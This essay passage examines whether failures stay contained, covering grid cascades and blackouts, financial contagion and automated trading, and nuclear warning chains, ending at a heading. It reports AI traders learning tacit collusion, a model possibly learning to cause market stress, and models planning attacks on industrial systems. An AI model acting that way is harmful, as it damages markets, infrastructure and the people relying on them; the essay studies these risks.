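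Some proposals for resilience could make matters worse if Yudkowsky is right. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience proposals into four groups and think three of them would help whatever AI turns out to be. Those three include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. The fourth includes encouraging competition and publishing powerful models openly, so that defenders everywhere can use them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but open release is irreversible, so it would be a trial whose errors people might be unable to correct.

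## Do failures stay contained? Power grids

Resilience and trial and error both depend on most failures staying small enough for the rest of society to repair. Power grids are a good test case because engineers have studied their failures in detail and most other services need electricity. The major blackouts on record show how far a failure can travel through a grid and what stops it. AI did not cause these blackouts, so any claim about what it might add is an inference.

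### How a blackout spreads

A grid sends power along many lines at once, and the laws of physics, rather than the operator, determine how much each one carries. When a line disconnects, its share moves immediately to the others. Suppose three identical parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts (MW). If each is carrying 60 MW and one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each and keep working. If each is carrying 70 MW, the remaining two would have to carry 105 MW each, so they fail as well.

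A heavily loaded line heats up, stretches and sags, and it may touch a tree and short-circuit. Protective relays, which measure current and voltage, then trip circuit breakers to isolate the line. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), this protection can also spread a failure. A severe overload can produce high current and low voltage, as a short circuit does, so a relay may disconnect a line that has no fault, which pushes more power onto neighbouring lines.

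Power stations can make a failure worse. All the generators on a grid turn in step, at 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. They slow down when demand exceeds supply and speed up when supply exceeds demand. If the frequency or voltage goes too far outside its normal range, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which can widen the imbalance. As a defence, grids automatically cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest, which is called load shedding.

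The task force concluded that people cannot stop a cascade once it has begun. It ends because the disturbance weakens with distance, dense high-voltage networks absorb it, and the broken lines eventually cut the failing area off from its neighbours. Parts of that area can survive as electrical islands if they generate enough power themselves.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

The engineer Ian Dobson and colleagues have used a branching process, a model first developed for family trees, to describe how outages multiply. Qi, Ju and Sun (2014), in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, define its main quantity, λ, as the average number of further outages that each outage causes directly. One initial failure causes λ more on average, those cause λ² more, and so on. If λ is below 1, the average total is

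1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

This gives an average total of 2 failures when λ is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8 and 20 when it is 0.95. Small changes in λ therefore matter most when it is near 1. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about 0.2 failures to that average, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 10.

Cascade sizes also vary widely around the average. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption for many unlikely events, then at λ = 0.95 about 39% of initial failures cause no others. A few very large cascades bring the average up to 20. An operator could therefore see years of harmless faults on a grid that was close to a major blackout.

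At λ = 1, small cascades are still the most common, but there is no longer a typical maximum size. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020) explains that above 1, a cascade either dies out early or spreads through much of the system. At λ = 1.1, for example, about 82% of single failures still die out, and the other 18% keep spreading until working parts run low. Some researchers conjecture that grids drift towards λ = 1 by themselves, but the mechanism is unclear.

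Utility records confirm that large cascades are less rare than a short record might suggest. *Using historical utility outage data to compute overall transmission grid resilience* (2019) groups line outages that occurred close together in time and fits a curve to the group sizes. On that curve, a ten-line cascade is about 1/360 as common as the loss of a single line. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) fits the same kind of curve to outages that spread as fast as protective relays act, and gets a ratio of about 1/12,000. These results suggest that most large cascades build up more slowly than that, which may give operators a chance to intervene.

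Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out the physics. It also treats λ as constant, although each lost line weakens the grid. In the example of three lines carrying 60 MW each, the first failure causes no others, but a second would overload the last line. Any measured λ therefore averages over calm and dangerous days.

### Failures that cross between networks

A grid also depends on communications and computers, which need power. Suppose each failed power line causes an average of 0.5 further line failures and 0.3 computer failures, and each failed computer causes an average of 0.5 further computer failures and 0.3 line failures. An engineer who studied only the lines would calculate λ as 0.5 and expect two failures in total. But each failure causes an average of 0.8 others, so the average total is five. Qi and colleagues found the same effect in simulations of a standard test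 grid, which was closer to the critical point when they counted several types of outage together.

The best-known theory of such links comes from the physicist Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues, in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), which *Nature* published in 2010. In their model, every node in one network depends on a node in another, so a failure can pass back and forth. A single network breaks up gradually as nodes fail, but two interdependent networks can collapse abruptly. A few very well-connected nodes help a single network survive random failures but make interdependent networks more vulnerable to them.

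Power engineers objected that electricity does not spread like an infection from one node to the next. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) compared measures based only on a network's shape with the size of simulated blackouts, and concluded that the shape alone can mislead. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) found that grids were much more vulnerable in a more realistic power model than in a simple contagion model. It also found that linking a grid to a communication network can make the grid safer.

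The harm a link does depends partly on what happens when it breaks. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, a node fails whenever the node it depends on fails. But if real power equipment can keep running after it loses its controller, the failure spreads no further along that link. An AI system that advises operators is thus a much smaller hazard if the grid can run without it. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) describes how the number of connections between grids also matters, since a few let each grid absorb the other's excess load, while too many let large cascades pass between them.

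### Ohio, August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout left an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. It began in the territory of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. According to the task force, FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled just after 14:14 while processing an alarm. It gave no sign that it had stopped, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean nothing was wrong.

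At 14:41 the main server running the alarm program failed. The backup took over as designed, but the stalled program moved to it as well, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. This was a common-mode failure, because the second computer protected FirstEnergy against broken hardware but not against a fault in the software that both computers ran. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08, saw that its programs were running and believed they had fixed the problem. The alarms were still frozen, but the technicians did not ask the control room whether they worked.

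Meanwhile the grid was weakening. Three major lines hit trees and disconnected:

- at 15:05, carrying 44% of its rated load;
- at 15:32, carrying 88%;
- at 15:41, carrying 93% of its emergency rating.

Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, but none of the three was overloaded when it failed. They failed because trees had grown too tall, so poor trimming was also a common-mode failure.

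The operators had other warnings. A neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's screens showed nothing unusual and the operator dismissed the call. The regional coordinator received alarms but missed them. FirstEnergy's control room did not tell its technicians about the alarm failure until 15:42.

At 16:05:57 a fourth major line disconnected because its relay treated an overload as a fault. The task force judged that no one could have averted the cascade after that. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units had shut down. Most of New England separated from the surrounding grid and kept its power, and the grid to the south and west was mostly unaffected. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rotating blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States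 range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The alarm fault lay somewhere in about four million lines of code, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). But the task force put most of the blame on FirstEnergy's poor communication, training and tree trimming. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, went further and refused to accept "the alarm processor failed" as a cause, because the real causes were decisions by people and organisations. An inquiry into an AI-related blackout might well reach a similar conclusion, since someone would have decided how far to rely on the AI.

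### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 spread much faster, and mainly through rising voltage rather than overloaded lines. Alternating current carries reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without delivering energy. A surplus of it raises the voltage, so a grid needs equipment that can absorb it. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, explain that Spanish power plants were absorbing reactive power when high voltage made some of them disconnect. Each disconnection removed some absorption and pushed the voltage higher at the next plant.

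In the half hour before the blackout, power swung back and forth across the European grid twice, from 12:03 to 12:07 and from 12:19 to 12:21. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators, reports that the Spanish and French operators took steps to damp the swings. The steps worked, but they also raised the voltage, which started the trouble.

Just after 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW in 48 seconds. These plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they now absorbed about 100 units (megavars) less. Spain also had shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, but operators had to connect them by hand. Only about 58% of their capacity was in use, and there was no time to add the rest. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official inquiry, and the association's earlier chronology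 give the sequence that followed:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants near Granada disconnect, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
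| 12:33:24 | The Iberian system collapses |

The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed 27 seconds after the first large disconnection. Load shedding, which cuts demand, started automatically but could not stop the voltage from rising. Cutting demand helps when there is too little power, but it also tends to raise the voltage. Spain and Portugal had prepared for a power shortage rather than a rise in voltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the event the first of its kind in Europe, although the remedies it recommends use existing technology.

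Spain and Portugal lost their entire national loads, 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The rest of Europe, apart from a small area of France, was almost unaffected. That helped recovery, because operators could draw power from France at 12:44 and from Morocco at 13:04. Some hydroelectric plants in Spain could also start without outside power. Two Portuguese plants with the same ability started at 16:11 and 17:26, after failed attempts. Operators finished restoring Portugal's transmission grid at 00:22, nearly 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at about 04:00, after about 15 and a half hours.

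Both blackouts spread far beyond where they began, and both were survivable. Restoring power depended on neighbouring grids that still worked and on equipment that had disconnected before it was damaged. A failure that reached every neighbouring grid or destroyed large transformers would be much harder to recover from.

### Where AI could change the odds

Operators can use AI to forecast demand, to decide which power stations should run (known as dispatch), and to control equipment directly. They can usually correct for a forecast error in time because they keep spare generation ready, but a wrong command to a circuit breaker takes effect at once.

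Forecasting errors are more serious if many operators use the same model. Suppose ten operators each make a typical error of 100 MW. If the errors are independent, some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel and the typical error in the total is about 316 MW (100 × √10). If all ten use a model with the same flaw, they err in the same direction and the total error is 1,000 MW. Spare generation that covers the independent errors might not cover the shared one.

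This is a common-mode failure, and it does not necessarily change λ. If k parts fail at the start, the average total becomes

k/(1 − λ)

When λ is 0.8, one initial failure leads to five in total, and ten simultaneous ones lead to fifty. AI could therefore make blackouts larger by making each failure more likely to cause others, or by causing more simultaneous failures at the start.

AI could also make blackouts smaller. The official inquiry found that only automatic controls could have acted in time in the last 38 seconds before the Iberian collapse. Albustami and Taha have designed a conventional mathematical tool that estimates whether the next disconnection will set off others. In their simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that caused a second disconnection within the time the relays took to act. A fast controller,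 with or without AI, might use such warnings to keep λ down. But it would have to work in conditions that seldom occur, so a model trained on past data would have few examples to learn from.

Forecasts of an AI-caused blackout have little evidence behind them so far. Gartner (2026), a business research company, predicted in February that misconfigured AI would shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. In its example, a model misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off whole regions. This is physically possible, since grids already shed load automatically. But Gartner made the prediction in a press release without a published method, as the trade publication CybersecAsia points out, and gave no probability.

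### Data centres that leave the grid together

The best-documented connection between AI and grid stability is how data centres respond to voltage dips, which involves no decision by an AI model. Data centres, which run AI along with many other computing services, switch to batteries and generators to protect their computers. When many do this at once, the grid suddenly has far more power than it needs.

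NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes one case from 10 July 2024. A device that protects a power line from lightning failed, and the line's automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect it, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand dropped off the grid, although the utility's equipment had worked correctly and disconnected none of it.

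NERC traced most of the loss to a counting rule in the data centres' controls. Typically, if the controls detected three voltage dips within a minute, they moved the building to backup power and kept it there until someone switched it back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counts about 60 connections at 25 to 30 substations, the largest of which dropped 85 MW. Losing any one of them would not have mattered much, but losing them together was dangerous, and that happened because many buildings had the same rule.

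A larger event followed two years later. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reports that a line in Northern Virginia failed at 7:56 on the morning of 22 July 2026. Data centres taking 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect. Demand across PJM's grid fell by almost 3,800 MW, or 3.8%. Operators brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and there was no blackout.

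The event combined a common-mode failure with a short cascade. Many data centres left the grid in response to the same fault, which caused more to leave. For every megawatt in the first wave, 0.37 MW left in the second, and PJM reports no third. One event cannot establish a value of λ, and the second wave might have been larger on a smaller or weaker grid. *Large Load Risk*, written by Henry for the reliability body for Texas, notes that the change in frequency was measurable across the whole eastern grid, which took longer than usual to recover.

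In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, writes that no individual setting was wrong, but companies reused the same designs from one campus to the next, so "correlated design produced correlated tripping". NERC counted two losses of more than 1,000 MW in 2025 and many smaller ones. American regulators have ordered standards for large computing loads, and PJM expects rules in 2027 on staying connected through brief disturbances. Trial and error may work here, because the losses have been visible and harmless enough for engineers to learn from. But data centres are growing in number and size while the rules are still being written.

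### Could AI help someone cause a blackout deliberately?

An attacker can choose the moment when a grid is weakest and strike several places at once, which raises both k and λ. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates that about 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week for such an attack to do $100 billion of damage. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

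In the GovAI scenario, 100 million people lose power for a week, or 700 million person-days. The worst attack so far was 10,000 times smaller, which works out to about 70,000 person-days, as if a city of 70,000 people lost power for one day. This gap is reassuring about attacks, but accidents have come much closer. The 2003 blackout affected half as many people as the scenario, though most of them for a shorter time.

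The GovAI researchers examined two ways of causing such damage: destroying equipment that is hard to replace, and starting a cascade and then preventing recovery. They found that the difficulty is in coordinating many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, rather than in any single technical obstacle that AI might remove. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such attacks, but outside a war they have strong reasons not to, since the victim might retaliate. An AI system that let less skilled attackers do so would probably pose worse dangers in other fields.

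Attacks causing $10 billion in damage look considerably easier, and the researchers think this may be a more useful threshold for deciding when developers need extra safeguards. The upper estimate of the 2003 blackout's cost in the United States was also $10 billion, so damage on that scale is possible without destroying the grid. However, that blackout involved overgrown trees and an alarm that failed to sound, and an attacker could not count on either.

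AI models are getting better at part of the work. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial systems and asked them to plan attacks. Three produced a workable plan in roughly 90% of attempts, but three that Frenos considered frontier models did so in only 18% to 32%. Frenos did not name the models. The test covered only planning, and carrying out a plan would also mean dealing with defenders and unfamiliar equipment. If AI agents also become good at coordinating long operations, they would weaken the main obstacle that the GovAI researchers identified.

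### What would show that AI raises λ?

Utilities already record line outages, so researchers can estimate λ before and after operators adopt AI. Qi and colleagues group outages into cascades, sort each cascade into generations, and divide the number of outages after the first generation by the total. If λ rose more at utilities that adopted AI than at similar utilities that did not, that would be evidence of harm. The comparison would have to account for weather, demand and the spread of wind and solar power, which can also change λ.

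Small changes in λ would be hard to detect. If further outages occur roughly at random, it would take about 1,700 outages in each group to distinguish a λ of 0.5 from 0.55 with reasonable confidence. The most dangerous conditions are also the rarest, so the average might barely change even if AI made cascades much worse on a few days a year.

Incident records could give earlier warning. An investigator might find that an AI system responded to one failure with an action that caused another, or that several operators' forecasts went wrong in the same direction at the same time. With data centres, the warning sign would be a second wave of disconnections that grows relative to the first. If the second wave shrank after the new rules took effect, or λ stayed flat as utilities gave AI more control, that would be evidence against the worry. Line outage records alone cannot settle the matter, because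 they don't include which AI model an operator was using, what it recommended or whether anyone overruled it.

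## Do failures stay contained? Financial markets

While a failing line in a power grid passes its load to neighbouring lines, a financial firm in trouble passes on its losses through market prices, so it can harm firms it has never dealt with. When it sells shares or bonds in a hurry, their prices fall. Everyone else who owns them becomes poorer on paper, and those who bought with borrowed money may have to sell too.

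### How forced sales spread

Suppose a fund owns assets worth 100 and owes 90. Its equity, the part that belongs to its investors, is 10, and its ratio of assets to equity is 10 to 1. If prices fall by 2%, the assets are worth 98, the debt is still 90 and the equity is 8. The ratio is now more than 12 to 1. To get back to 10 to 1, the fund can hold only 80 of assets, so it must sell 18 and use the money to repay debt. In general, a fund that wants to keep its ratio at L after a loss has to sell

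loss × (L − 1)

With a ratio of 10 to 1, each pound lost leads to nine pounds of sales.

If selling 18 lowers the price by a further 1%, the fund's remaining assets of 80 lose 0.8, and it has to sell another 7.2. Each round of selling is smaller than the one before, and the fund sells about 29 in total.

Now suppose ten identical funds hold the same assets. Together they sell 180, and the price falls by 10% instead of 1%. Each fund's remaining 80 of assets loses 8, which is all the equity it had left, so all ten fail after a loss that one fund selling alone could have survived.

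This example leaves out buyers. Investors with spare cash often buy when prices drop, and lenders may give a fund more time. Large sales by similar funds can therefore happen without causing a crisis, as they did in 2026. After the conflict with Iran began, hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to make similar bets on government bonds sold some of those bonds. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports that their net borrowing against British bonds fell by £19 billion, or 21%. Their selling amplified the rise in bond yields (yields rise when prices fall), but the market kept working. Later in the year, hedge funds selling French bonds helped push up French yields, with limited effects elsewhere, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The Bank does not attribute either episode to AI.

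### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the summary of a joint investigation by two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). At 14:32 a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

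The manager left the selling to an algorithm. Each minute, it aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. This works well if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. If such trading doubles the market's volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, the algorithm doubles its sales from 900 to 1,800, even though there are no new buyers.

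By 14:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that all longer-term sellers together had sold about 80,000, while longer-term buyers had bought only about 50,000.

At 14:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains that this mechanism prevents an avalanche of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. Buyers then returned and the price began to rise. The pause was therefore enough to end the fall, even though the algorithm that had started it kept selling until 14:51.

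The trouble had already spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved abnormally. Pausing was prudent for each firm, but together the pauses removed most of the offers to buy. Some sell orders then matched placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use, and some shares sold for a penny. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from their levels moments earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. By about 15:00 most prices had returned to sensible levels.

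The market-wide trading halts did not take effect because the indices had not fallen far enough, as Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) describes the trading pause for individual shares that regulators soon added. Finding all the causes took longer. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with misleading other traders on the day of the crash by placing large E-Mini orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty, though researchers still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

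### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how one faulty software release nearly destroyed the firm. Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 engineers moved the counter this code used to detect when an order was complete, and never retested the code without it.

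In July 2012 Knight installed a new version of the router, a few servers at a time. The new version reused a switch that had once activated the old code. A technician forgot to update one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the switch activated the old code, which kept sending orders to exchanges after the customers' orders were complete.

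Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the old code, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the router. During the incident, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Returning to an earlier version is a standard remedy in a staged release, but here the earlier version contained the fault, so removing the new software activated the old code on those servers too.

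Knight had no procedure for halting the router automatically, and the trades continued until the firm stopped sending orders. In an earlier failure, in October 2011, one of its trading desks had mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that fault without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, and the SEC criticised this response as too narrow. The 2011 failure met the first two conditions for trial and error, since Knight noticed it and survived it, but the firm learned too little from it to prepare for the next one.

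Knight's trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, which affected other investors, some of whom gained. But Knight bore most of the loss. It came close to bankruptcy, the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports, and merged with another trading firm the following year. The flash crash spread much further, from one futures contract to thousands of shares, because other firms' systems reacted to the falling price by selling or withdrawing. Knight sold nearly as much as it bought, which probably helped prevent a similar market-wide price movement.

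Both events are good evidence that automation can turn a small mistake into a large one before anyone understands it. But they involved fixed rules that people had written, so they are weaker evidence about AI systems that learn or choose their own strategies.

### What AI might change

*Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, 2025) argues that AI could make markets calmer most of the time but crises more intense. When prices fall, each bank or fund has to choose whether to hold or to sell before the others do. If AI systems judge a shock to be small, they may buy and steady the market. If they judge it to be serious, each has a reason to sell first, and all can act so quickly that a crisis that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours. Systems that learn from similar data are also more likely to reach the same judgement at the same time.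 The argument is theoretical, and no financial crisis has yet tested it.

Laboratory results on herding are more reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated a classic experiment with language models in place of people. Each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Herding means ignoring the hint and copying the others. The models relied on their own hints more than people do, though they could be led to herd when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit.

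But AI traders can act alike without copying one another. In the experiment, the traders received different hints. If many firms instead give the same news to the same model, each may sell without following the others, and the effect on the market will be the same as if they had herded.

In a different experiment, AI traders learned to collude. Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji put reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, into a simulated market (*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, 2025). The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but they ended up trading less aggressively than competitors should, and they all made higher profits. In calm markets, the programs learned to punish any rival that traded too aggressively. In noisy markets, each program gave up aggressive trading after some unlucky losses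 and never learned that it would have been profitable, a mechanism that requires no sophistication. Both mechanisms made the market less liquid, so it was harder to trade without moving the price. The programs were far simpler than current AI agents, and real markets have many more participants.

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank had also raised the possibility, in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it.

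So far, few firms let AI act with much freedom. In March 2026 the committee found that the Bank of England's evidence did not show firms using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but it expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives figures from an October survey of British financial firms:

| What the firm's AI agents may do | Share of firms |
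|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures cover all kinds of work and count firms regardless of size. Traders think autonomous trading is still far away (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). But even a small number of firms could matter, since Knight's router normally carried only about 1% of American share trading.

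The Bank of England is also running an experiment, Project Logos, with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The project places AI agents in simulated markets as portfolio managers. Business Quarter describes the design but gives no results. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, has drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. In June 2026 it "strongly" encouraged company boards to consider safeguards for autonomous systems, according to MEXC's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

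### Halts, kill switches and central banks

Markets have an advantage over power grids because people can pause them. In the United States, trading in all shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic. A halt gives people time to check whether news is true and whether their own systems are working, and gives buyers time to find money.

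A kill switch is narrower because it cuts off one program or firm while everyone else carries on. It could have saved Knight most of its losses. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, wants to go further, and Seers (2026) reports that the Bank is considering switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if AI went wrong. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) argued that central banks must adapt quickly to AI agents. She doubts that people can realistically approve every action an agent takes.

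Neither tool removes the need to sell. If trading stops after the first 2% fall in the earlier example, each fund still has to sell 18 when trading resumes, unless a lender gives it more time. A central bank can help by lending cash to banks against good assets, so that they don't have to sell those assets or demand immediate repayment from their own customers. It can also buy the assets itself. In autumn 2022, when British pension funds that had borrowed money had to sell government bonds into a falling market, the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of the bonds in 13 trading days. Regulators then required such funds to keep larger reserves, and the Bank of England found that the funds coped well with the turmoil of March 2026.

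Many market errors are survivable because exchanges can cancel trades, central banks can create money, and a company's factories are still there after its share price collapses. But central bank loans cannot rescue a firm that owes more than it owns, and the 2008 crisis caused long recessions even though governments and central banks intervened on an enormous scale.

The tools also work better in some markets than in others. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund (Adrian 2026) warned that AI may bring fast, automated trading to assets that people now trade privately or through scattered dealers. Those markets may have no single exchange that can halt trading. Speed is also a problem for central banks, because officials normally take time to decide whether and how to lend. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore suggest that some lending may have to start automatically under rules set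 in advance. But firms might take bigger risks if they knew exactly when help would come, and an AI trader might learn to trigger the lending.

### If many institutions relied on one model

Suppose the ten funds all follow advice from one supplier's model, and it misreads a piece of news and recommends selling. This would be a common-mode failure, and a halt might not correct it. The five-second pause in 2010 worked because some traders looked at the low price and decided to buy. If the funds consulted the same model again during the pause, they could return with the same orders. The halt would still help if other investors used different models or their own judgement, or if the supplier found the fault in time.

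Switching off the model everywhere would stop the bad advice, but it would also remove every buyer that depended on it. In 2010, some shares traded for a penny because too many automated traders withdrew at once. Switching off the model could cause the same problem unless firms had another way to trade.

A supplier could also cause a failure like Knight's at all its customers by sending them a faulty update on the same day. Updating a few customers first would limit the damage if someone monitored them closely. Knight updated its servers in stages but didn't notice the fault until the market opened.

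Central bank lending would hold up better, since a central bank's ability to create money does not depend on any AI supplier. The central bank could act as the buyer the market lacked, one with a different opinion. But loans would not help customers whose bank could not make payments because its systems had failed. Seers reports that, for this case, the Bank of England is considering what Breeden calls "enhanced recovery", in which one bank would take over another's basic functions. That would work only if the bank taking over did not depend on the supplier that had brought down the other.

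Regulators still have little control over such suppliers. British law lets them supervise technology companies on which the financial system depends, but as of April 2026 the government had not yet placed any company under that law. Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The government said it expected to make its first decisions by the end of the year. The Bank of England is also considering a stress test of AI's effects on finance, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Such a test would be most useful if it simulated every bank losing the same model at once, because banks tested separately might each show that they had a working backup even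 if all the backups ran on the same model.

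## Do failures stay contained? Nuclear command and warning systems

Financial exchanges can cancel mistaken trades, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. A country that launched in response to a false alarm would probably be attacked in return. Nuclear command is therefore the clearest existing case of a system in which one error may not be survivable, since a full nuclear war between two countries with large arsenals could leave too little for anyone to rebuild and try again. Some smaller errors would be survivable. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, because they would presumably have taken it for an accident.

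### From sensor to order

Two American senators investigated their country's warning system after a series of false alarms. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe a chain that worked roughly like this:

1. Satellites detect the heat of rocket motors soon after launch, and radars pick up the missiles minutes later.
2. Computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, analyse the data and send the results to three other command posts.
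3. Duty officers at the four posts confer. If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, more senior officers join a "threat assessment conference".
4. If the threat persists, a "missile attack conference" brings in the president, who can order a launch.

The satellites and radars check each other. Sunlight might set off a satellite's heat sensor, but it should not also produce a radar track of a missile.

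A missile from a Soviet silo would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could have taken much less. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would have had three to seven minutes to decide after the attack was detected and assessed.

The time was short because of policy as well as physics. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, traces the pressure for speed to American war plans that gave priority to destroying missile bases, air bases and command centres quickly. In Podvig's account, by contrast, an alarm could lead Soviet leaders to issue a "preliminary command", which only made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before giving the launch order. Russian doctrine has mentioned launching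 on warning since 2020, though Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably stayed the same.

False indications were routine. From January 1979 to June 1980, American duty officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, about two a week. Four led to a threat assessment conference, and NORAD's own computers and communications equipment caused two of those. No missile attack conference had ever taken place.

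### November 1979 and June 1980

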